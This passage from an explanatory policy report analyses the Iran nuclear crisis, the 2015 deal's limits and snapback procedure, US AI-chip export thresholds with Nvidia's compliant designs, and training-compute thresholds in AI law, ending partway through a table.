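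The case for the attack rested on Iran's uranium. Iran had enough for ten bombs, kept inspectors away from it and would not agree to a long halt to enrichment. In early February the IAEA had seen satellite images of regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored the uranium. Trump still said in November that he was "totally convinced" of the need to strike, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

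In AP's *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, called the attack unprovoked aggression in the middle of negotiations. The Arms Control Association considers it illegal. Many lawyers accept force in self-defence against an imminent attack, but Iran was not known to have a nuclear weapon or to have decided to build one. Critics can also cite Grossi, who said in October 2026 that he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its ruined plants after either round of strikes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This weakens the claim that Iran was rushing to recover, though it doesn't show what was happening in tunnels he could not enter.

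### What became of the assurance

Iran was attacked twice even though it had kept its enrichment below 90 percent and, according to American intelligence, had not decided to build a weapon. The implied assurance that a state will not be attacked if it stays below a red line appeared to have failed.

The attackers' best answer is that they had never promised to spare Iran if it stopped short of a weapon. Obama's red line implied such a promise, but Trump had replaced it with a demand for zero enrichment and a sixty-day deadline, which by his count expired the day before Israel struck. Israel had never accepted Obama's line at all. Because a promise from one government did not bind the other, in practice Iran could find safety only by staying within the stricter limit. Iran had reason to know this, since Netanyahu had drawn Israel's red line in front of the UN General Assembly.

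This answer works better for 2025 than for 2026. Even in 2025, the attack came two days before a sixth round of talks was due, which made negotiating look like poor protection against attack. By February 2026 Iran was, by its own account, no longer enriching. If so, it was meeting the demand for zero enrichment, but only because its plants were in ruins, and it had not promised to keep meeting it. The first strikes of the new war killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. A limit on enrichment cannot reassure leaders who expect to be killed even if they respect it.

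Khamenei had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, which Levite and Dalton think some officials cited in internal arguments for stopping short of a bomb. They suggest that Iran's leaders may now reasonably conclude that stopping short left them vulnerable, especially compared with North Korea, which built its weapons and escaped attack. But the threat of attack is now extremely believable. A leader in Tehran who ordered a bomb would have to expect that Israel or the United States might find out and strike before it was ready. Iranian officials still say that they will keep what they have and go no further. There is no public evidence that they have gone further, but without inspections there would probably not be any.

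### Where matters stood in December 2026

A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June. It required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived American sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would have put Iran much further from a bomb. Mixing a kilogram of 60 percent uranium with about 19 kilograms of natural uranium gives 20 kilograms at 3.67 percent. The mixture would still hold about three-quarters of the separative work, but starting from uranium at that level, the imaginary plant would need 70 days instead of 5 to make enough for one bomb. The memorandum collapsed within weeks. Fighting resumed in July, and the United States restored its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

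The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency stated that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or "whether it contains nuclear material". Grossi had said in June that most people believed the stockpile was still near Isfahan.

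Iran will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met its conditions. Iran's security chief has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. On 1 December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* also quotes his summary of the American position: "You cannot let Iran have a nuclear weapon." Obama said nearly the same thing in 2012, when inspectors could still weigh the uranium.

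## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: numerical limits, staged breaches and the return of sanctions

In July 2015, Iran signed up to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran kept to its main limits for three and a half years, except that it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water. It began to break them in 2019, a year after Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

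### Several limits in place of one

Netanyahu's 2012 red line did not restrict centrifuges. The 2015 deal limited them, along with all the other main quantities that determine breakout time. The deal's text is an annex to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it.

| Quantity | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
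| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | 15 years |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes, later 90 | 15 years |

The first three limits together kept Iran about a year from a bomb's worth of uranium. Iran's oldest centrifuges each do roughly 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Producing enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,360 units starting from natural uranium, and the permitted stock would save about 940. The remaining 4,420 would take a little under a year. With 739 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent instead of the permitted 203, the same centrifuges would have needed only five months.

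Before the deal, Iran needed only a few months to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, explains that the negotiators wanted enough time to organise a response if Iran rushed to build one. They judged a year reasonable but not necessarily the minimum.

The deal's numerical limits were arbitrary, but Iran had agreed to them and inspectors could check them. Instruments at Natanz measured enrichment continuously, and inspectors could visit daily. The more serious criticism was that most of the limits would expire, which would have let Iran shorten its breakout time legally.

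### A tenth of a tonne too much

Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are good at making plutonium. On 25 October 2016 inspectors found that Iran's stock had reached the limit of 130.0 tonnes. The head of the IAEA expressed concern to Iran on 2 November, but six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Iran then announced that it would prepare to send 5 tonnes abroad, fifty times the excess, and the stock fell back below the limit within weeks. The inspectors also reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment.

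Iran had also exceeded the limit in February, when it had 130.9 tonnes, according to a Reuters report reposted by Human Rights Voices (2016). Nobody imposed a penalty either time.

Whether Iran had broken a rule was debatable. Under the deal, Iran had to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which the text "estimated to be 130 metric tonnes". The Reuters report *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (Murphy, 2016) called this figure a soft limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016) argued that Iran had no excuse, because it had kept producing after the warning and could have poured the surplus into a river. That argument is fair, but the excess was about two days' output from Iran's plant and did not bring Iran closer to a bomb.

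### How snapback works

The deal's main penalty was the return of the UN sanctions, usually called snapback. The procedure has six steps:

1. A government that believes another is breaking the deal complains to a joint commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. The foreign ministers can take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can also give a non-binding opinion in that time.
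3. The commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complainant is still dissatisfied and considers the breach "significant non-performance", it may notify the Security Council.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member drafts one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

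A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A veto normally protects the accused, as when China and Russia blocked the oil cap on North Korea. Under the Iran deal, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not stop them. The complainant also decides whether a breach is significant, and it can end the process by telling the Council the matter is resolved.

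### One penalty for every breach

Snapback kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it was too severe for small violations. Satloff (2015), in *What's Really Wrong with the Iran Nuclear Deal*, compared it to a legal system in which the death penalty is the only punishment, so anything less than a capital crime goes unpunished. Iran had declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A government that invoked snapback over a tenth of a tonne of heavy water would therefore have risked losing the inspections and the limits on enrichment. In the enforcement condition, d was close to zero and K included the whole deal.

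Dennis Ross of the Washington Institute, a former American diplomat, expected Iran to cheat at the margins to shift the baseline, and he wanted it penalized for every violation. Obama's officials answered that they had milder options than restoring all sanctions. Adam Szubin of the US Treasury told senators that "snapback does not have to be an all or nothing", according to Sanction Law's *Szubin on Snapback Sanctions*. Washington could restore some of its own sanctions and leave the rest suspended. The deal's dispute procedure also allowed a dissatisfied party to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

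Graduated penalties were available, but nobody had agreed which penalty went with which breach. A later Washington Institute analysis argued that the deal's first two years had proved the critics right, since Iran's small violations went unpunished. But until Washington withdrew, Iran did not follow its small heavy water excesses with larger breaches, probably because it wanted to keep the sanctions relief it was getting.

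### Iran's steps from 2019

Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran had no sanctions of its own to restore and could respond only by reducing its compliance. The Stimson Center's *An acute power imbalance helped doom the Iran nuclear deal* argues that American law let Washington leave "without cause or consequence to Americans".

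Iran waited a year after the United States left the deal. On 8 May 2019 it gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its oil sales and banking from American sanctions, and it then took a new step away from its commitments about every two months.

| Date | Iran's step | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stock limit, at first by about 1 percent | Exporting or diluting the excess |
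| July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5 percent | Lowering the level and diluting the product |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Removing the new machines, though engineers would keep what they had learned |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | Stopping the centrifuges and removing the uranium |
| January 2020 | Renounced the limit on the number of centrifuges | Removing any extra machines |
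| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent | Diluting the product |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Readmitting inspectors, who could not fully reconstruct what they had missed |

Iran also told the IAEA in November 2019 that it had exceeded the heavy water limit again. Its stock was 131.5 tonnes, only slightly more than in February 2016, but this time the excess was part of a deliberate campaign. An excess of about the same size can be a bookkeeping lapse or a threat, and the two differ in V, the value of preventing what comes next.

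Iranian officials said that they would reverse the steps once they got the promised sanctions relief. This assurance and Iran's decision to leave inspections alone at first made each step easier to tolerate. But the steps added up, and by February 2020 Iran had about 1,020 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, five times the limit and enough for one bomb if enriched further.

In mid-2019, Trump administration officials tried to draw a red line at the combined effect of Iran's breaches by calling any reduction of the one-year breakout time unacceptable. Nephew, who had helped to negotiate the deal, objected that Iran could not tell when it would cross this line, because estimates of breakout time depend on assumptions that the two governments did not share. He added that Washington had already used up most of its penalties short of war. Both objections proved right. The breakout time fell well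 below a year, and the United States responded with more sanctions but did not attack.

### Europe's slow complaint and Washington's failed one

Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, six months after Iran's first breach. The procedure is meant to take 35 days, but the parties can extend it by consensus. Within two weeks the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the commission, announced that they needed more time. The procedure led to no penalty, and the Europeans waited five and a half years before going to the Security Council.

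Britain, France and Germany had reasons to delay the snapback of UN sanctions. They blamed Washington for the crisis, they hoped that a new president would rejoin the deal, and snapback would have freed Iran from the limits it still respected. They also had few smaller penalties to use, because American sanctions had already driven most European companies out of Iran. In October 2023 they kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift that month. They also sponsored several IAEA resolutions criticising Iran. After one in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and after another that November, it began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow.

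The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. In a letter to the Security Council (United Nations, 2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 names it among the participants and that leaving a non-binding deal could not change a binding resolution. The other parties replied that a government that had quit was no longer a participant. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, advised other states to respond with a "collective shrug", and most did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the UN secretary-general declined to act because of the uncertainty, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. The American reading was at least arguable, but UN sanctions only work if other governments apply them.

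### The European trigger of August 2025

Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August the three European governments notified the Council of significant non-performance. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors full access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and negotiated with Washington. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reports that Iran offered only limited access.

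On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time (midnight GMT). The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so the UN's limit went from 3.67 percent to zero.

China, Iran and Russia maintain that the trigger was invalid because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. The deal gives the second objection some support, since it requires a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. But Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the parties to use the procedure, and the 30 days start with the notification. The text therefore probably favors the Europeans.

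Their legal victory has been hard to put into practice. By September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts to track violations, as Iran's state-run Press TV reported in *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, insisted that the sanctions still bind every state. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Washington wants an independent, multilateral panel to monitor them. The reversed veto restored the sanctions, but creating a panel to monitor them required an ordinary vote, which a permanent member can still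 veto.

The Europeans brought back sanctions when they had the least to lose and the sanctions could achieve the least. Iran had already abandoned the deal's limits and had kept inspectors out of the bombed plants since June. The sanctions still did some harm, because they led Iran to declare the Cairo agreement on inspections void, some time before it formally cancelled the agreement in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

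### Graduated penalties elsewhere

The usual alternative to one severe penalty is a graduated response, in which penalties grow with the size or number of violations. The best-known evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which studied communities that had shared a limited resource for generations, such as irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines and mountain land in Switzerland and Japan. In most of the lasting ones, a first offence drew a small penalty and repeated offences drew larger ones, up to loss of access. In some Japanese villages, a guard might settle a minor offence by demanding sake.

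Ostrom argued that a small penalty works because most users are willing to obey if others do. It shows the offender that someone is watching, and it reassures everyone else. Her explanation fits the heavy water case well but fits the 2019 breaches poorly, because Iran announced them itself and wanted everyone to notice. The users Ostrom studied also watched one another daily and depended on the same water or pasture, whereas Iran and the United States had few ties that either was afraid to lose.

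Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that wins a case may raise tariffs only by an amount equivalent to the harm to its trade. In 1999 the United States asked to penalise $520 million a year of European trade over the EU's banana rules, and arbitrators allowed $191 million. The EU agreed to change the rules in 2001. Also in 1999, arbitrators allowed penalties of about $117 million a year over the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The EU accepted the tariffs for more than a decade as the price of keeping the ban.

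In the river dispute, suppose each point above 40 percent is worth 4 units to the upstream neighbour, and the downstream country announces penalties of 1 for the first point, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. The neighbour takes two points, incurs penalties totalling 4, and stops at 42. An all-or-nothing penalty of 60 would stop it at 40 if the penalty were certain. But if the neighbour sees only a 5 percent chance that anyone will impose it over one point, the expected penalty is 3, and the neighbour takes the point. Graduated penalties meant to hold the line at 40 percent have to start above 4.

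A series of lines with rising penalties is therefore better than a single line at stopping drift, as long as the first penalty outweighs what the violator gains and the declarer can bear the consequences of imposing it. It is weaker against a government that values the forbidden thing more than anything the declarer can take away. It also needs a severe final penalty, which snapback could have been, and a way to lift penalties when the violator complies again. By 2019 Washington had already imposed most of its penalties while Iran was complying, so it had little left to punish a breach or reward a return to compliance.

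Iran also escalated gradually, answering an American breach with small, announced and mostly reversible penalties, much as advocates of graduated response recommend. The deal's many separate limits gave it many possible steps. These steps did not bring back sanctions relief. The Europeans wanted to help but could not make their banks defy Washington, and the Trump administration, which could have lifted the sanctions, treated each step as a reason for more pressure.

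## Chip export controls: products designed to fit under the limit

Iran exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal openly, to put pressure on other governments. A company that faces fines and prosecution for crossing a limit has little reason to do that, but a strong reason to sell products just under it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, answered each version of the rules with a chip designed to comply. Few doubted that Washington would punish an illegal sale by a company like Nvidia, so the credibility of the threat mattered less than which chips the limits still allowed.

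### Two numbers, and a chip had to reach both

In export rules meant to slow China's military modernisation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) defined a restricted chip by two quantities. The first was processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding traffic to its own memory.

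A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second. The agency would normally refuse the licence. The agency used the highest figures in the maker's manual or brochure, so the limit was precise and easy to check.

The limits closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, which scored 4,992 on processing performance and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400. It then made the same change to its newer H100 to produce the H800, which was still legal to export even though it scored more than three times the limit on processing performance.

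The controls covered only chips that reached both the processing performance and connection speed thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering either number. It lowered connection speed, which customers would miss less. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step. If a step takes an H100 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 of exchanging data, the H800's slower connection raises the exchange to 22.5 milliseconds and makes the whole step about 11 percent slower. Cutting processing performance to just under 4,800 instead would have raised the arithmetic to 330 milliseconds and made the step about three times as long.

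These timings are invented. Slow connections reduce performance more in larger clusters, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the transfer rate as a criterion, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, and the A800 and the H800 came under the controls.

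The agency also expected Chinese buyers to get around a limit on performance alone by buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as a restricted one. It therefore added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China if they notified the agency and it did not object within 25 days.

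The density limit made evasion expensive. A chip scoring just under 2,400 avoided both tiers only if its density was below 3.2, which requires an area of at least 750 square millimetres. An H100 scores about 15,800 with an area of 814 square millimetres. To sell such a chip freely in China, a maker therefore had to use nearly as much silicon as an H100 for about 15 percent of the arithmetic.

Nvidia made that chip, the H20, and began selling it in 2024. It scored 2,368, which was 1.3 percent below the second tier. Since the transfer rate no longer counted, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, because neither rule had limited memory. The agency had exempted chips not meant for data centres if they scored below 4,800, so Nvidia cut the score of its best gaming card from about 5,300 to about 4,700 for Chinese customers.

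The table compares the chips with the Commerce Department's limits. The chip figures are Nvidia's specifications, with those for the H20 taken from trade press reports. The densities are calculated using the chips' areas.

| Limit or chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip transfer, GB/s | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit, October 2022** | 4,800 and | 600 | No limit | No limit |
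| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| **Limit, October 2023: licence** | 4,800, or 1,600 with | No limit | 5.92 | No limit |
| **Limit, October 2023: notification** | 2,400 with, or 1,600 with | No limit | 1.6, or 3.2 | No limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

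### Why memory matters for running a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The limit for an H100 is about 48. Arithmetic is hardly a constraint, because each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the H20 could do that some 2,100 times a second if the weights arrived fast enough.

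The H20, an export chip with 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, was nearly 20 percent faster at generating text for a single user. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then reads the model's weights once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Processing a long prompt also depends mostly on arithmetic. The H20 was much worse for training, since it would take nearly seven of them to match one H100's arithmetic.

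Each measure was a proxy for one part of the capability. Chip-to-chip transfer matters most for large training clusters, processing performance for training in general, and memory bandwidth for writing answers. The division is also less clean than it was in 2022, because developers now train models partly on text that the models themselves generate, which makes fast memory useful in training too. (Limits on the computation used in a training run depend on a proxy as well; see "Training compute thresholds in AI law".)

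According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips but were ordering more H20s by early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Some may also have been stocking up before a widely expected ban.

### From a security limit to a bargaining item

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. The limits now covered memory, which earlier ones had not, but they used an existing product as the threshold instead of a number. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a charge of $4.5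 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed.

The government reversed the decision that summer as part of a truce in its trade war with China, as Fortune (2025) reported, although nothing about the H20 had changed since April. Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. But by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In its quarterly filing that autumn, summarised by Game Industry Library (2025), Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 revenue under the new licences.

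In December 2025 Trump announced that he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to let Nvidia sell China the H200, with 25 percent of the sales going to the US government. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing performance, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which chips still required a licence. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained off limits.

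The Commerce Department carried this out in January 2026 without moving the 2023 thresholds. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, is just under both limits. The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips, unlike in 2022, when Nvidia designed a chip to comply with the rules.

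Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. That cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's share of sales more than the number of chips it can receive. The 25 percent became a tariff, which the government could collect because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

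Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw the export control agency, argued that controls should "evolve with changes in technology", and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen American industry. This is a fair defence of raising a threshold as the best chips improve, since one fixed at 4,800 restricts more ordinary products every year. But his argument does not explain why the change came out of a deal between two presidents that included a payment. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

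### Approved, not shipped

The United States relaxed the limit, but China then declined most of the chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they pulled back after guidance from their own government. One reason, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, was that Chinese officials feared the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through American territory for the US government to collect its share of the proceeds.

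EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that records released by a House committee showed licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Still, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

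American policy turned again in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department barred data centres outside the United States from serving Chinese clients with significant computing power unless they had a licence. The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason.

The November rule closed a gap that the government had known about for years. In 2023 a commenter warned the export control agency that Chinese companies could rent restricted computers abroad, and the agency replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, estimated that by 2026 overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The chip thresholds had limited where powerful chips could go, which is not enough if the aim is to limit who can use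 them.

### Did the thresholds slow China?

Chinese companies have behaved as if the controls hurt them. They rented capacity in South-East Asia and waited for scarce chips, and smugglers found buyers. Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia impacts China's AI supply chain* relays a report that the Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. Most Chinese developers still train new models on Nvidia chips, and the research firm Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the arithmetic performance of Huawei's best chip. After the November rule, Tencent's president said that the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company might scale back its data-centre plans.

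Huang argues that the controls mostly gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who expect further curbs to prompt more domestic innovation. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests that its officials believe it too, or at least value independence enough to forgo the chips. China was also trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so the thresholds cannot explain all of Huawei's growth.

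Much of the evidence on both sides concerns other controls. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, also part of the 2022 rule, probably do more to keep Huawei's output low than any limit on what Nvidia could sell. Tencent and Alibaba were complaining about the ban on renting.

Judged on the thresholds alone, the 2022 limit mainly shaped products. Chinese buyers got a slower connection but kept all of the H100's arithmetic for the year or so that the limit lasted. The 2023 limit cut the arithmetic of the best chip that Nvidia could freely sell them by about 85 percent. That is a real constraint on training, though the chip was still very good for running models. The 2023 limit worked better because it replaced "and" with "or" and because evading it took more silicon. Nvidia still designed a chip 1.3 percent under the limit, much as firms and taxpayers cluster just below thresholds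 in labour and tax law (see "Fixed rules, open standards and ways to divide a continuous scale").

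## Training compute thresholds in AI law

US chip rules limit the hardware that Chinese companies can buy. Lawmakers in Europe and America have also set thresholds for AI models themselves, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 trillion trillion.

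### What crossing each threshold triggers

President Joe Biden set the first of these limits in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The other three are in statutes.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
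| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; the largest firms also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with disclosures filed with the state | In force from January 2027 |

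*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, for example by submitting benchmark results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

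Crossing any of these thresholds is legal, and a developer risks punishment only if it neglects the duties that follow. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began mildly, with formal questions that its AI Office sent to developers on 24 August, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In California, according to BillTrack50, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is very little for a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations.

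A compute threshold is therefore a red line only in a loose sense. It resembles the lines that help a government judge when to react, which need no threat behind them. The threat applies to failing to notify or report, which is a yes-or-no matter. This removes most of the marginal problem, because nobody has to decide whether a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is worth a confrontation. K in the enforcement condition is small, roughly the cost of sending a letter. But a threshold that is easy to enforce can still be in the wrong place, and most of the argument about these laws is over whether training compute identifies the right models.

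### The case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for regulating compute on four properties. Large amounts are detectable because they require buildings full of chips. Governments can deny people access to it because chips are physical goods. Compute can also be measured, and only a few companies supply the chips.

A developer can also calculate the total before training starts. Nvidia's H100 chip does at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s would then pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290. A company that assumes 30 percent when the true figure is 40 will report a quarter less compute than it used, but an error of that size matters little when one threshold is ten times the other.

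Testing what a model can do requires at least a partly trained model. The Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability. The Commission still prefers compute for now because this measure combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

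Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call it the best current tool for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but insufficient for regulating them on its own, and they see capability tests as a supplement to it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the threshold triggers only registration or reporting, because the developer of a harmless model caught by accident only has to do some paperwork. A ban would need a much better measure. This is a good defence of the American laws but a weaker one of the European law, which can require a developer to change how it builds and protects a model.

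### Why the same number means less each year

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has an appendix comparing compute with uranium. One difference that matters for a fixed limit is that the enrichment work needed to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium never changes, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better ways to design and train models.

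If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that once took C operations takes

C / gᵗ

operations t years later. Earlier studies had put g at roughly three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many different tests on one scale and got estimates that were higher but broadly consistent with the earlier ones. The table uses three and six.

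| Years later | Operations needed, threefold a year | Operations needed, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
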